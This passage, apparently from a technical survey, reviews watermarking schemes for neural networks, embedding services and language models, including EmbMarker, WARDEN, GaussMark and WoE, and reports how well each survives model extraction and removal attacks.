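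A successful retraining attack needed at least 20,000 unlabelled pictures for CIFAR-10, out of a training set of 50,000, and about half a million for ImageNet. Transfer learning reduced the CIFAR-10 requirement to 5,000. Computing was cheap by comparison. Training the ImageNet network on rented hardware cost about $43 from scratch and $10 with transfer learning.

### A student that starts as a copy of the teacher

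*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* reports one result that seems to contradict all this. A watermark that can only be verified with the weights was still at 100% after 50 epochs of distillation (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

The threat model explains this. The thief already has the owner's weights, loads a copy into the student, and fine-tunes it with the owner's answers as labels. By the information argument, the answers don't need to carry the mark because the starting weights already contain all of it.

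The mark is a trigger set that the owner trains to withstand small changes in the weights. During training, the owner repeatedly adds random noise to all the weights and teaches the noisy network to give the chosen labels. To verify a suspect model, the owner makes many noisy copies of it, measures the share of trigger images that each copy gives the chosen labels, and takes the median. The noise makes it possible to guarantee a minimum for this median, which for one CIFAR-10 network is 51% as long as the thief moves the weights by a total distance of less than 1.

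Distillation moved them much further. At the higher of two learning rates, the weights travelled a distance of 17 to 20 in the first epoch alone, so the 100% result goes well beyond what the guarantee covers. It also has limits of its own:

| Attack on the copied network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on full probabilities | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Distillation on labels only | 100% | 100% | 5% |
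| Distillation on labels, with a penalty that pushes the weights away from their old values | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training with noise lowered the accuracy of the owner's model on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. By the paper's own account, the mark doesn't resist distillation into a network with random starting weights, which is consistent with Lukas and colleagues' findings on extraction in the strict sense.

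### A shared start without the mark

The theory left open an intermediate case between a random start and a marked one, in which the owner and the thief start from the same unmarked public model.

Work on subliminal learning suggests that a shared starting point matters. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. This worked when both models derived from the same base model and generally failed when they didn't. In a smaller experiment, a digit classifier had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to copy those three outputs on images of pure noise could then recognise more than half of the real digits. This also required the student to begin from the teacher's starting weights.

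Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough imitation step from a shared start can't take the student away from the teacher. The core of the argument fits in two lines. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of how strongly each answer responds to each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's answers differ from the student's by JΔ. One step of imitation, with step size η and squared error as the loss, then changes the student's weights by

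δ = η·JᵀJΔ,

and the overlap between the two changes is

Δ·δ = η·‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, whatever inputs the thief sends.

A watermark needs more than that. For a key row k, the owner cares about the projection on that one row, which changes by

k·δ = η·(Jk)·(JΔ).

Here Jk is the effect on the answers of moving the weights along the key row. The projection doesn't move if this effect is zero, and it may move the wrong way even if the effect is nonzero, because Δ includes everything the teacher learned about its task and the theorem constrains only the total.

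A model with two weights shows the difference. Let f(x) = a·b·x, and let teacher and student both start at a = b = 1. Training changes the teacher's weights to a = 2 and b = 1, so it answers 2x. The student is then trained to imitate those answers. Its two weights play the same role, so they grow together and stop at about 1.41 each, where their product is 2. This reduces the distance between the student's weights and the teacher's from 1 to about 0.72.

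The student inherits the owner's bit if the bit is defined as 1 when a is greater than 1.2, but not if it is defined as 1 when a is clearly greater than b, because the student's two weights are equal. A student that starts at a = b = −1 ends at a = b = −1.41. It gives the same answers but doesn't inherit the bit under either definition.

So a shared start makes it possible for a weight mark to transfer, but doesn't make it likely. No published experiment seems to settle whether it happens. Cloud and colleagues looked for behaviour rather than secret bits, and the extraction tests by Lukas and colleagues used random weights or weights from an unrelated task. The missing experiment would be inexpensive. A researcher could write Uchida's mark into a public model during fine-tuning, distil the result into a second copy of the public model, and apply the key to that copy. The units would not need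 aligning because they would still be roughly in their original order. A weak effect would take many bits to detect. If each bit were right 55% of the time, about 2,500 bits would put the result five standard deviations above chance, and ten runs with different 256-bit marks would supply them.

### Trigger sets and the thief's choice of inputs

An owner can check a trigger set through an API, but an extracted model may not have learned it. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, tested triggers on brain-inspired classifiers that store one very long vector per category, and on ordinary neural networks for comparison. Each owner trained the model on 50 secret inputs, such as geometric patterns, with random labels. The thief queried the model with real task inputs, recorded only the labels it returned, and trained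 a new model of the same design on these answers.

The ordinary networks' results are the easiest to interpret, because all of them had learned the triggers almost perfectly.

| Task | Triggers matched by owner's network | Agreement of extracted network with owner's | Triggers matched by extracted network | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50.0 | 98.5% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
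| Clothing pictures | 49.7 | 91.6% | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Spoken letters | 50.0 | 93.5% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Phone motion sensors | 50.0 | 90.8% | 7.7 | 8.3 |

These figures are averages over three runs. In every run, including those with the brain-inspired classifiers, the extracted model failed even a test that an innocent model would pass almost 1% of the time. When the thief instead fine-tuned the stolen network itself, the ordinary networks kept essentially all 50 triggers. Poursiami and colleagues explain the extracted models' failure much as *MEA-Defender* does, saying that the thief's ordinary queries never reach the region of the triggers.

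If this is right, unusual queries should carry more of the mark, and they do. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted CIFAR-10 classifiers watermarked with an older kind of trigger, a fixed pattern stamped on training pictures. When the thief sent ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the extracted models responded to 1.2% of the triggers if the service returned probabilities and to none if it returned labels. When the thief sent 20 million synthetic images from a generator, they responded to 85%. Lukas and colleagues similarly found that several trigger schemes that retraining removed on CIFAR-10 survived Knockoff Nets, an attack whose queries are photographs of unrelated things. The three white-box marks did not survive either attack.

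An owner can't rely on a thief to send strange images. Several designs instead try to pass the watermark to the copied model through the answers to ordinary inputs.

### Tying the mark to the main task

The remedy that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019 is called ingrain. The owner first trains a helper network on nothing but the trigger images and their secret labels. Then the owner trains the real classifier F with the loss

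L = task loss + λ · (difference between F's answers and the helper's answers, on ordinary training pictures).

The helper can't recognise digits, but it still produces an output for a picture of one, and that output depends on weights that memorised the triggers. The classifier imitates this output slightly, so the secret task has a small effect on every ordinary answer. A thief who trains a model on these answers copies that effect too. The owner still verifies the mark by sending the trigger images, which are also part of the classifier's training data.

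On MNIST, with 1,000 triggers, the students' rescaled scores were between 22% and 33%. Even the lowest of these scores is strong evidence of the watermark. The triggers have random labels, so guessing would get about 100 of the 1,000 right, whereas a score of 22% means about 300 correct. The probability of that happening by chance is below one in 10⁶⁰.

Yang and colleagues report that the student of a watermarked teacher was 1.3 to 2.6 points less accurate than the student of an unmarked one. The owner's model lost between one and five points, depending on λ. Results were worse on CIFAR-10, where the owner's accuracy fell from 84% to between 71% and 82% and the students' watermark scores were only 3% to 15%. With 10,000 triggers, the CIFAR-10 mark almost disappeared, scoring under 2%.

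Entangled watermark embedding (EWE), which Jia, Choquette-Choo and Papernot published in 2021, uses a training loss that makes the hidden activations for trigger images resemble those for ordinary pictures, so that the same units handle both. Lukas and colleagues found that the watermark survived retraining on both datasets but that transfer learning removed it.

Later tests of EWE disagree sharply. Mei and colleagues found that extracted CIFAR-10 classifiers responded to 15% of the triggers, and to 0.6% when the thief received only labels. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, measured over 99% with the same type of network and the same dataset. They used different extraction attacks, with 25,000 queries instead of 50,000, and probably different triggers, since their unmarked networks responded to 17.5% of them and Mei's to none. Survival rates depend on the mark,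 attack and settings, so rates from different papers aren't directly comparable.

#### Rehearsing the theft

Mei and colleagues let the owner practise. Alongside the real model, the owner trains a simulated stolen copy, and the two take turns:

1. The simulated copy takes a training step to imitate the owner's model on ordinary pictures.
2. The owner measures how badly the simulated copy does on the trigger set.
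3. The owner adjusts the real model so that imitating it would have taught the copy more of the triggers.

The last step works because the copy's new weights θ_S depend on the answers it imitated, and those depend on the owner's weights θ_T. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ_T = (∂L/∂θ_S) · (∂θ_S/∂θ_T),

where L is the copy's loss on the triggers. The owner adds the ordinary task loss, so the model doesn't forget its job. Only a few epochs of this are needed after normal training. The triggers in the main experiments were 500 pictures, for example trucks stamped with a learned pattern, which the model should call frogs.

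The extracted CIFAR-10 models responded to 99.9% of the triggers when trained on probabilities and 97.6% when trained on labels. The accuracy of the owner's model fell from 90.05% to 89.54%. On CIFAR-100, label-only extraction reduced the trigger response rate to 69%. The watermark also transferred to other architectures, including a small vision transformer that responded to 81% of the triggers. Extracting a second model from the stolen one didn't weaken the watermark.

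The watermark is weakest when the thief has some correct labels. When the student learned from the true labels together with the teacher's probabilities, the response on CIFAR-10 fell to 74% on average and varied widely between runs. Some of the high scores also matter less than they seem to. With synthetic queries on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 99% of the triggers worked, but the stolen model was only 12% accurate, too poor a copy to need tracing.

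#### A class that doesn't exist

After extraction, the thief has a new model and can attack its weights. Xiao and colleagues show that marks such as EWE share a vulnerability to such attacks. A stamped truck and a plain truck look similar but must get different labels, so the boundary between two categories has to pass between them. An attack that scrambles labels near such boundaries reduced EWE's response in the owner's network from 99.9% to about 9% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

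In the replacement method, the owner uses no stamped pictures, but collects images from several categories unrelated to the model's task and gives them all one label, as if they formed a real class. Two extra training terms are meant to help this class survive extraction. One aligns the class's average hidden activations with those of ordinary pictures at each layer, and the other keeps its members close together in the directions that extraction is expected to distort most.

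For verification, Xiao and colleagues measure the share of these images that get either the planned label or one particular second label, which the images tend to get after an attack. Counting both labels is more forgiving than counting one, and unmarked models score 7% to 15%. Extracted CIFAR-10 models scored 88% to 94%, and 75% to 79% after the boundary attack. Without the two extra training terms, the highest of these scores drops from 94% to 70%.

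The abstract gives a minimum of 70.15% after extraction and removal combined, but the paper reports only 64.67% for a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad categories. The owner's model lost less than half a point of accuracy in four of five tasks and 2.7 points on Imagenette, a ten-category selection from ImageNet.

#### Secret projections of the outputs

TwinMark, from *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026), is the design closest to Uchida's. The owner again uses a secret key to compute one number per bit and reads the bit from the number's sign, but computes the numbers from the model's outputs instead of its weights. The same 64-bit message goes into both the embeddings and the category scores, because a service may return either one and a thief's student model imitates whichever it gets.

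For embeddings, the owner runs a fixed set of inputs through the model, scales each resulting vector u to length 1, and computes

s = average of uᵀWu,

where W is a secret matrix for that bit. Training pushes s above zero for a 1 and below zero for a 0. Suppose that u is (0.8, 0.6) and W makes the formula u₁² − u₂². Then s = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and the bit is 1. A student that imitates the vector imperfectly and produces (0.75, 0.66) gets about 0.13, so the bit survives. For category scores, the owner adds a small coded pattern whose signs vary from class to class, and recovers the message by averaging the scores within each class.

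Karim and colleagues distilled CIFAR-100 teachers that had one mark in their embeddings and another in their category scores. Over ten runs, every student inherited the mark in the output it was trained to imitate, while the other mark stayed at chance. The teacher lost 1.3 points of accuracy, and students trained on embeddings scored 4.4 points lower on a nearest-neighbour test of their own embeddings. The mark also transferred to 39 of 40 students with other architectures.

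Unlike the other designs, the linear formula lets the owner prove that some bits are still right in a student. The owner measures how far the student's embeddings deviate from the teacher's and calculates from this the most that each s can have moved. Any bit whose s was further from zero than that must still be right. This guaranteed between 50 and 60 of the 64 bits in every student trained on embeddings. An unrelated model would match 50 or more only three or four times in a million.

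A thief can get around the mark by rotating all the embeddings by 45 degrees. The distances between them stay the same, so the service is just as useful, but (0.8, 0.6) becomes about (0.14, 0.99), s becomes −0.96, and the bit is read as 0. Karim and colleagues acknowledge this and also exclude services that return only a label or the few highest scores. For category scores, the removal methods they tried stripped the mark but also reduced accuracy.

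#### Comparing the evidence

| Design | Dataset | Mark in extracted models | Accuracy lost by the owner's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrain | MNIST | 22–33%, with guessing set to zero | 1–5 points |
| Ingrain | CIFAR-10 | 3–15%, with guessing set to zero | 2–13 points |
| Rehearsed theft (T2S) | CIFAR-10 | 98–100% of triggers | 0.5 points |
| Class-feature watermark | CIFAR-10 | 88–94% of images | 0.3 points |
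| TwinMark | CIFAR-100 | Detected in every student that imitated the marked output | 1.3 points |

The percentages measure how much of each design's mark survives, not how strongly a surviving mark incriminates a suspect. Ingrain's triggers have independent random labels, so each correct answer adds evidence and the owner can calculate the odds of a coincidence. The 500 stamped trucks used by Mei and colleagues all share one pattern and one target label, so they succeed or fail largely together and are more like one observation than 500. The owner has to test other people's models to find out how often innocent ones call a stamped truck a frog. The unmarked networks that Mei and colleagues tested did so 0.3% of the time on average, which is reassuring but based on five runs.

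## Experiments with marks that show in a model's answers

The classifiers in those tests return labels or a handful of scores. Embedding services and language models return much more information, which leaves more room for a mark. Three designs mark these answers in different ways. EmbMarker changes the embeddings that the service sends out and leaves the weights unchanged. GaussMark adds random noise to a language model's weights. Watermarking of Experts (WoE) trains a few parts of a language model to prefer certain tokens.

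### EmbMarker

Peng and colleagues proposed EmbMarker in the same 2023 paper that dismisses parameter watermarks. The owner randomly picks 20 trigger words of moderate frequency (between 0.5% and 1% in a large collection of texts) and a secret target vector t. When a customer sends a text, the service counts the different trigger words in it and computes

Q = min(number of trigger words, 4) / 4.

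It then mixes the text's true embedding e with the target:

returned embedding = [(1 − Q)·e + Q·t] / (length of the vector in brackets).

For a text without trigger words, the customer receives the true embedding. With one trigger word, the target embedding is mixed in with weight Q = 0.25. Suppose the true embedding e is (1, 0) and the target t is (0, 1). The mixture is (0.75, 0.25), which has length 0.79, so the customer receives (0.95, 0.32) after scaling to length 1. Its cosine similarity to the target is 0.32, up from 0, and its similarity to the true embedding is still 0.95.

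A model trained to imitate these embeddings also learns the pull towards t. The triggers are ordinary words, so the thief's own queries contain them, whereas they would not contain stamped pictures. Peng and colleagues also tested RedAlarm, an older method that uses a single rare token as its trigger. It failed on all four datasets because, they explain, the token hardly ever occurs in the thief's texts.

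To test a suspect, the owner needs the trigger words and the target, and the suspect's service has to return embeddings. The owner sends some texts made of four trigger words and others made of four non-trigger words, and measures how similar each returned embedding is to t. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of similarities. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and gives the probability p of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Peng and colleagues suggest alleging theft only if p is below 0.005.

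In the experiments, the owner's embeddings came from OpenAI's commercial service and had 1,536 entries each. The thief trained a model built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The accuracies in the table are for a classifier that a customer trains on the embeddings.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Extra similarity of trigger texts to the target | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
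| SST2 (sentiment) | 93.76% | 93.55% | 0.041 | below 10⁻⁵ |
| MIND (news topics) | 77.30% | 77.29% | 0.046 | below 10⁻⁵ |
| AG News (news topics) | 93.74% | 93.66% | 0.129 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Enron Spam | 94.74% | 94.78% | 0.062 | below 10⁻⁶ |

The mark therefore survived extraction and did customers almost no harm. It also passed to extracted models ranging from 29 million to 333 million parameters. Although the thief's data contained few or no texts with four trigger words, the extracted models had learned from many weak instances of the mark, and they responded more strongly when several triggers appeared together.

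The p-values are weaker evidence of theft than they look. A low value means that the two groups of texts differ in their similarity to the target, which can also happen in a model that wasn't stolen, because the words in the two groups mean different things. With unmarked embeddings, Peng and colleagues could report only that p was above 0.03 on AG News and Enron Spam. Only tests on other people's models can show how often a model that wasn't stolen gives a low value.

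EmbMarker doesn't help when a thief copies the weight file, which is the case where parameter watermarks are useful. The software that serves the embeddings adds the mark, so the copied weights don't contain it.

### How thieves removed it, and what replaced it

Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *WARDEN*, removed the mark with an attack they call CSE, for clustering, selection and elimination. The thief collects embeddings from the service and sorts them into groups. Within each group, the thief compares how similar pairs of texts are according to the service and according to a public embedding model. Pairs on which the two disagree strongly are suspicious, because a shared pull towards t distorts the distances. The thief then computes the main directions that the suspicious embeddings have in common and removes each of them from every embedding:

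e′ = e − (c·e)·c, where c is a direction of length 1.

In the small example, c = (0, 1) turns (0.95, 0.32) into (0.95, 0). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (1, 0), the true embedding.

The secret target lay almost entirely within the directions that the attack removed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. On MIND, the extra similarity fell from 0.047 to 0.006, and accuracy fell from 77.19% to 75.51%. On SST2, p rose from below 0.001 to above 0.04, and accuracy fell from 93.12% to 90.46%. The thief can't know in advance whether a service marks its embeddings, and using the attack on unmarked embeddings can reduce accuracy substantially. On unmarked SST2 embeddings, accuracy fell from 93.42% to 87.04%.

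WARDEN, the replacement that Shetty and colleagues propose, uses several secret targets, each with its own group of trigger words. The owner tests for every target and alleges theft if any test succeeds, so the thief has to remove them all. This makes CSE less effective but raises the risk of false accusations. Shetty and colleagues saw misleadingly low p-values on unmarked models when they used many targets, and suggest this happens because some trigger words are close in meaning to a target. Repeated testing adds to the risk, since five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) criticizes both EmbMarker and WARDEN for inserting the same components into each marked embedding, which makes them relatively easy to find and remove.

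The next attack, from Shetty's thesis on embedding services, changed the thief's queries. The thief rewrites each text several times, requests an embedding for every version, and averages the results. Rewriting often removes the trigger word. If only one of five versions keeps it, the target's weight in the average falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. The attack evaded EmbMarker and WARDEN in most of the thesis's tests.

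*WET* (2024) therefore uses no triggers. The owner multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix before sending it out. To test a suspect model, the owner reverses the multiplication on its embeddings and checks whether the results match the originals. Paraphrasing has no effect on the mark because every embedding carries it. But the matrix is vulnerable because each row is a rearrangement of the same numbers, so a thief who recovers one row has every row.

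The thief can also defeat it much more simply by moving every entry of each embedding along by a fixed number of places, which leaves all the similarities between texts unchanged. *RegionMarker* (2025) explains that the reverse transformation then no longer recovers the original embeddings. If the thief deletes some entries, the matrix no longer has the right dimensions. A variant of EmbMarker that Peng and colleagues had already tested can avoid this problem. The owner uses the embedding of a secret text as the target, and later asks the suspect's service for its own embedding of that text. The service applies the same changes to this embedding as to all the others, so the comparison still works. For the same reason, the variant withstands the rotations that defeat TwinMark.

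Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, tested four marks against all of these attacks. Their own mark, GeoMark, depends on a text's meaning instead of its words. The owner picks a target embedding and five anchor embeddings that are far from the target and from one another. If a text's embedding is among the 4% closest to any anchor, the service adds 0.4 times the target to it and rescales the result. A good paraphrase has nearly the same meaning, so its embedding usually stays close to the same anchor. Another of the four, EspeW, hides its signal in selected entries of each embedding.

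The table gives the number of datasets, out of four, on which the owner could still detect the mark in the extracted model.

| Attack | WARDEN | EspeW | WET | GeoMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CSE | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Paraphrasing with a translation model | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Shifted entries | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Deleted entries | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

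Paraphrasing defeated WARDEN in one of eight cases here, far less often than in Shetty's thesis. The two sets of tests used partly different paraphrasing tools, so it isn't clear how reliable the attack is.

Chen and colleagues count p < 0.05 as detection, which is ten times the 2023 threshold. GeoMark's weakest result, a p-value below 0.002, would also have met the stricter 2023 threshold. But every attack in the table is older than GeoMark, and a thief who knows how the anchors work might attack it more effectively.

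In the same study, Chen and colleagues rebuilt RegionMarker, which marks a text's embedding depending on the region of meaning the text falls in, and ran its test on models extracted from unmarked embeddings. The test falsely detected a mark on AG News and MIND, with p below 10⁻¹⁰. An owner who read this p-value as the probability that a developer was innocent would have been nearly certain of an honest developer's guilt. GeoMark's p-values for unmarked embeddings were all above 0.38.

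### GaussMark

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) is designed to let a provider check whether a given text came from its language model. The provider chooses one weight matrix in one layer and adds to each weight a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The added numbers, ξ, are the secret key. The model then runs as usual, with no added delay.

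To test a text y, the owner uses the original weights, without the noise, to compute the gradient g of the text's log-probability. The gradient contains one number for each marked weight, which tells how much more probable the text would become if that weight increased slightly. The test statistic is

ψ = (ξ·g) / (σ·‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the noise made this particular text more probable, ξ·g is positive. A model with the noise in its weights tends to write such texts, so its ψ values are usually positive.

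If a person or another model wrote the text, the text is independent of ξ. The gradient g is then a fixed list of numbers, and ξ·g is a sum of independent normal variables with a standard deviation of σ·‖g‖. Therefore ψ follows the standard normal distribution exactly. It exceeds 1.64 in 5% of cases, 2.33 in 1%, and 4.75 in one in a million. This false positive rate is far better founded than the p-values for embeddings, because it needs no assumption about what texts from other sources look like. It does require that the owner chose the key without reference to the text, because a dishonest accuser could construct a key afterwards, as with Uchida's scheme.

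#### How much text it needs

Consider a toy model that makes 10,000 choices between two words and has a separate weight for each choice. Without noise, every choice is fifty-fifty. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a probability to about 52.5% or 47.5%, which no reader would notice. But the choices agree with the noise slightly more often than not, and over the whole text ψ averages about

σ·√10,000 / 2 = 5.

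With 1,000 choices, the score averages 1.6, so it usually falls below a threshold of 2.33. In a real model, each choice depends on many noisy weights, so the shifts can be larger and the owner needs less text.

Block and colleagues used GaussMark to mark Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini, then had each model continue 1,000 news-like texts. They detected the mark in a larger share of longer texts. Phi-3.5 Mini was the hardest to mark because its answers are more predictable, so the noise has fewer chances to change them. The researchers acknowledge that GaussMark generally needs more text than some methods that change how each token is chosen.

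In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) report more exact rates for GaussMark, which they adapted to two mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks. With texts of 300 tokens and a false positive rate of about 1%, they detected 86% of the marked texts from one model and 88% from the other. An owner who can query a suspect service can also add up the gradients of many answers and calculate ψ from the total. The false positive rate stays exact as long as the prompts don't depend on the key.

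Block and colleagues found little loss of quality. On school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 63.0% to 61.1% and Phi's rose from 84.2% to 85.5%, with standard errors of about one percentage point. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the marked Llama beat the unmarked one 45% of the time, just below the range of 46% to 54% for the unmarked model against itself. The adapted version reduced quality much more, lowering benchmark accuracy by about three points and raising perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another model, by 38% to 44%. It puts noise into every subnetwork of a layer, so these results may not apply to ordinary models.

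#### Why the noise can be detected and Uchida's bits can't

Block and colleagues call GaussMark a white-box method because the test needs access to weights, but these are the weights of the owner's own model. The suspect model only needs to return text, so an owner can use the test on a model behind an API.

In Uchida's method, the owner multiplies the key by the suspect's weights, whereas in GaussMark they multiply it by a gradient computed from the suspect's text and the owner's own weights. The earlier model with two weights, f(x) = a·b·x, shows what the owner can learn from answers alone. Suppose that a and b both start at 1 and the owner adds noise of 0.02 to a and 0.01 to b. The model's answer is now 1.0302·x. It would be exactly the same if the owner had added 0.01 to a and 0.02 to b. The owner can tell from queries that the product has risen by about 3%, but not which weight rose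 more.

A bit defined as "a is greater than b" therefore cannot be read from the model's answers. But the gradient of the product at the starting point is (1, 1), so ξ·g is 0.03 for either choice of noise. GaussMark's test uses only the part of the noise that affects the answers, and with so many random numbers, some of the noise almost certainly does. Uchida's bits, by contrast, depend on the exact values in the file, including differences that have no effect on any answer.

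Yan and colleagues defeated all nine white-box marks they tested by rewriting the weights without changing the model's function. These rewrites don't help a thief against GaussMark, because they leave the probability of every text unchanged and the owner computes the gradient on a copy whose weights are still in their original order.

GaussMark doesn't offer everything that a mark in the weights can. It carries no message, and its test gives only a yes or no for each key. An owner could still trace a leak by giving every customer a copy with different noise and trying all the keys on the leaked model's text, with a threshold that allows for the number of customers. A positive result doesn't prove that the suspect has the weights, because a service that secretly forwards its customers' questions to the owner's API would also test positive.

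Block and colleagues did not test whether GaussMark survives extraction. A comparison table by te Lintelo and colleagues lists it as surviving distillation, but they measured survival only for their own method. The theory doesn't rule out survival, because the model's answers contain a trace of the noise. To inherit the mark, a student model would have to learn a very large number of tiny preferences, and nobody seems to have measured how many it learns.

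### A mark in a few experts

WoE is a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The owner uses a secret seed to choose a quarter of the vocabulary as a "green list" and three experts in different layers of the second half of the network. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the largest search space of the eight models tested, these three experts are hidden among 1,020 candidates.

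The owner then trains only the chosen experts. Wherever a token passes through at least one of them, the training target is the model's usual distribution for the next token with the green tokens made more likely:

target = softmax(z + δ·g).

Here z is the model's list of scores for all tokens, g is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the others, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. At the most common setting, δ = 3, the target multiplies the odds of a green token by about 20, although the experts learn this only partly. Everywhere else, the target is the original distribution. The training changes at most 0.006% of the model's parameters.

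The test needs the seed, the marked model, an unmarked copy and a suspect text. The owner runs the text through the marked model to see where the chosen experts become active, and counts the green tokens that follow these positions. The unmarked copy shows how many to expect:

Z = (H − Σμ) / √(Σ μ(1 − μ)).

H is the number of green tokens, μ is the probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at a position, and the sums run over the positions where the experts were active. Suppose the experts are active at 111 of 300 positions and μ is always 0.25. The expected count is then about 28, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If 54 of those 111 tokens are green, Z is about 5.8, close to the average score for marked texts from OLMoE, one of the smaller models.

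te Lintelo and colleagues don't convert Z into a probability, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. They measure how high it gets for four kinds of innocent text: the unmarked model's own, human writing, text from another family of models, and text from a harmlessly fine-tuned relative. The threshold is the highest of the four values that 99% of each kind stay below. This is a sensible precaution. A threshold based only on the unmarked OLMoE's text would have flagged 4.7% of human writing.

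Across the eight models, they detected an average of 92.5% of 300-token marked texts. Each model's average false positive rate was between 0.4% and 1.3% on fresh human writing, text from other model families and text from fine-tuned relatives. They detected only about half of the 100-token marked texts from the two models they examined most closely, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Marking raised perplexity by 14.0% on average and lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points, although accuracy on programming tasks fell by 1.8 points.

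#### The distillation test

To test extraction, te Lintelo and colleagues gave a marked model 40,000 openings of 50 tokens each, taken from web pages, and had it write 512 tokens after each one. They then fine-tuned a student model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the resulting texts, about 20 million tokens in all. The student is a dense model, so it has no experts and every token passes through the whole network. For comparison, they trained another student the same way on text from the unmarked model.

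| Teacher | Texts detected from the marked model's student | Texts flagged from the control student |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.1% | 1.3% |

The student can't have inherited any arrangement of weights, because it has nothing that corresponds to the marked experts. It has learned to prefer green tokens in roughly the contexts where the teacher's chosen experts would have been active, and the owner finds those contexts by running the student's text through the teacher. The threat model assumes that the thief distils stolen weights, but the student trains only on text, so a student trained on the same text bought through an API should carry much the same mark.

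The evidence becomes stronger with more text. If the flags were independent, an innocent student with a 1.4% flag rate would have five or more of ten texts flagged about once in eight million tries, while the marked student would do so about 99% of the time. The flags aren't fully independent, since an innocent model might favour some of the green tokens by chance, so the true odds are less extreme. Te Lintelo and colleagues recommend including control students when setting the threshold.

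Compared with their marked teachers, the students had 18.5% and 21.0% higher perplexity and scored 2.4 and 3.1 points lower on benchmarks. These differences measure how much performance the thief loses through distillation. Determining how much of that loss is due to the mark would require a comparison with the control students.

The thief can also attack the mark directly. Fine-tuning a stolen copy for 1,000 steps reduced detection to 60% for OLMoE and 66% for DeepSeek, while detection with the adapted GaussMark fell below 40% on both. Having another model paraphrase the texts reduced detection further, to 35% and 57% respectively. When a service always picks the most probable token, false positives become a problem, with up to 5.5% of innocent texts crossing the threshold.

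### Changes that alter the answers

GaussMark fits the 2023 description of a parameter watermark (specific noise on a model's parameters) better than Uchida's scheme does, but an owner can test for it without seeing the suspect model's weights. WoE also puts its mark in the weights, and the mark carries over to models extracted from the marked one.

| Mark | What the owner changes | What the owner needs for the test | What the suspect must provide | After extraction |
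|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida's | One layer's weights | Key | Weights | Lost in retraining |
| EmbMarker | Embeddings, as the service sends them out | Trigger words and target | Embeddings | Detected, unless the thief removes it |
| GaussMark | One weight matrix | Key and unmarked weights | Text | Not measured |
| WoE | Three experts | Seed, marked and unmarked models | Text | Detected in about 80% of texts |

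Wherever the owner makes the change, queries can detect it only if it alters the distribution of the model's answers and the owner has a test that can distinguish this alteration from ordinary differences between models. To survive extraction, the alteration must also appear in the answers to the thief's own queries, in a form that a model trained on those answers will learn.

Two further experiments with WoE support this. In one, te Lintelo and colleagues chose experts from the first half of the layers, keeping the training the same and the number of activations about the same. They detected only 3% of OLMoE's texts and 5% of DeepSeek's, compared with 94% and 90% with the usual choice of experts, because the early experts had barely learned to favour green tokens. In the other, they added GaussMark's noise to exactly the weights that WoE changes. They detected 46% and 39% of the texts, about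 half as many as with WoE. The noise also disturbed the answers less, raising perplexity by about 4%, compared with 13% to 16% for WoE.

Lu and colleagues train their mark into the hidden states of a model's written reasoning, at tokens that strongly influence the final answer, such as the digits in a mathematics problem. Their test relies on the token probabilities that some APIs return, and they consider remote tests of the output distribution infeasible without those probabilities. However, GaussMark and WoE show that a large amount of text alone can be enough.

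## Reported cases of copying, and how an owner might gain access to the weights

In three widely reported disputes over copied models, anybody could download the suspect model, so the accusers could get its weights. These cases show how much the weights help once an owner has them.

### Suspects that anyone could download

In January 2024, somebody posted a language model called Miqu-1-70B on the message board 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mistral had built that model on Meta's Llama 2.

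Mensch did not say whether the watermark was in the weights or in the text, or whether Mistral had used it to trace the leak. A different mark in each customer's copy, as in DeepMarks, could have let Mistral identify the source from the file alone. But Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, so it could also have found the leaker by asking them.

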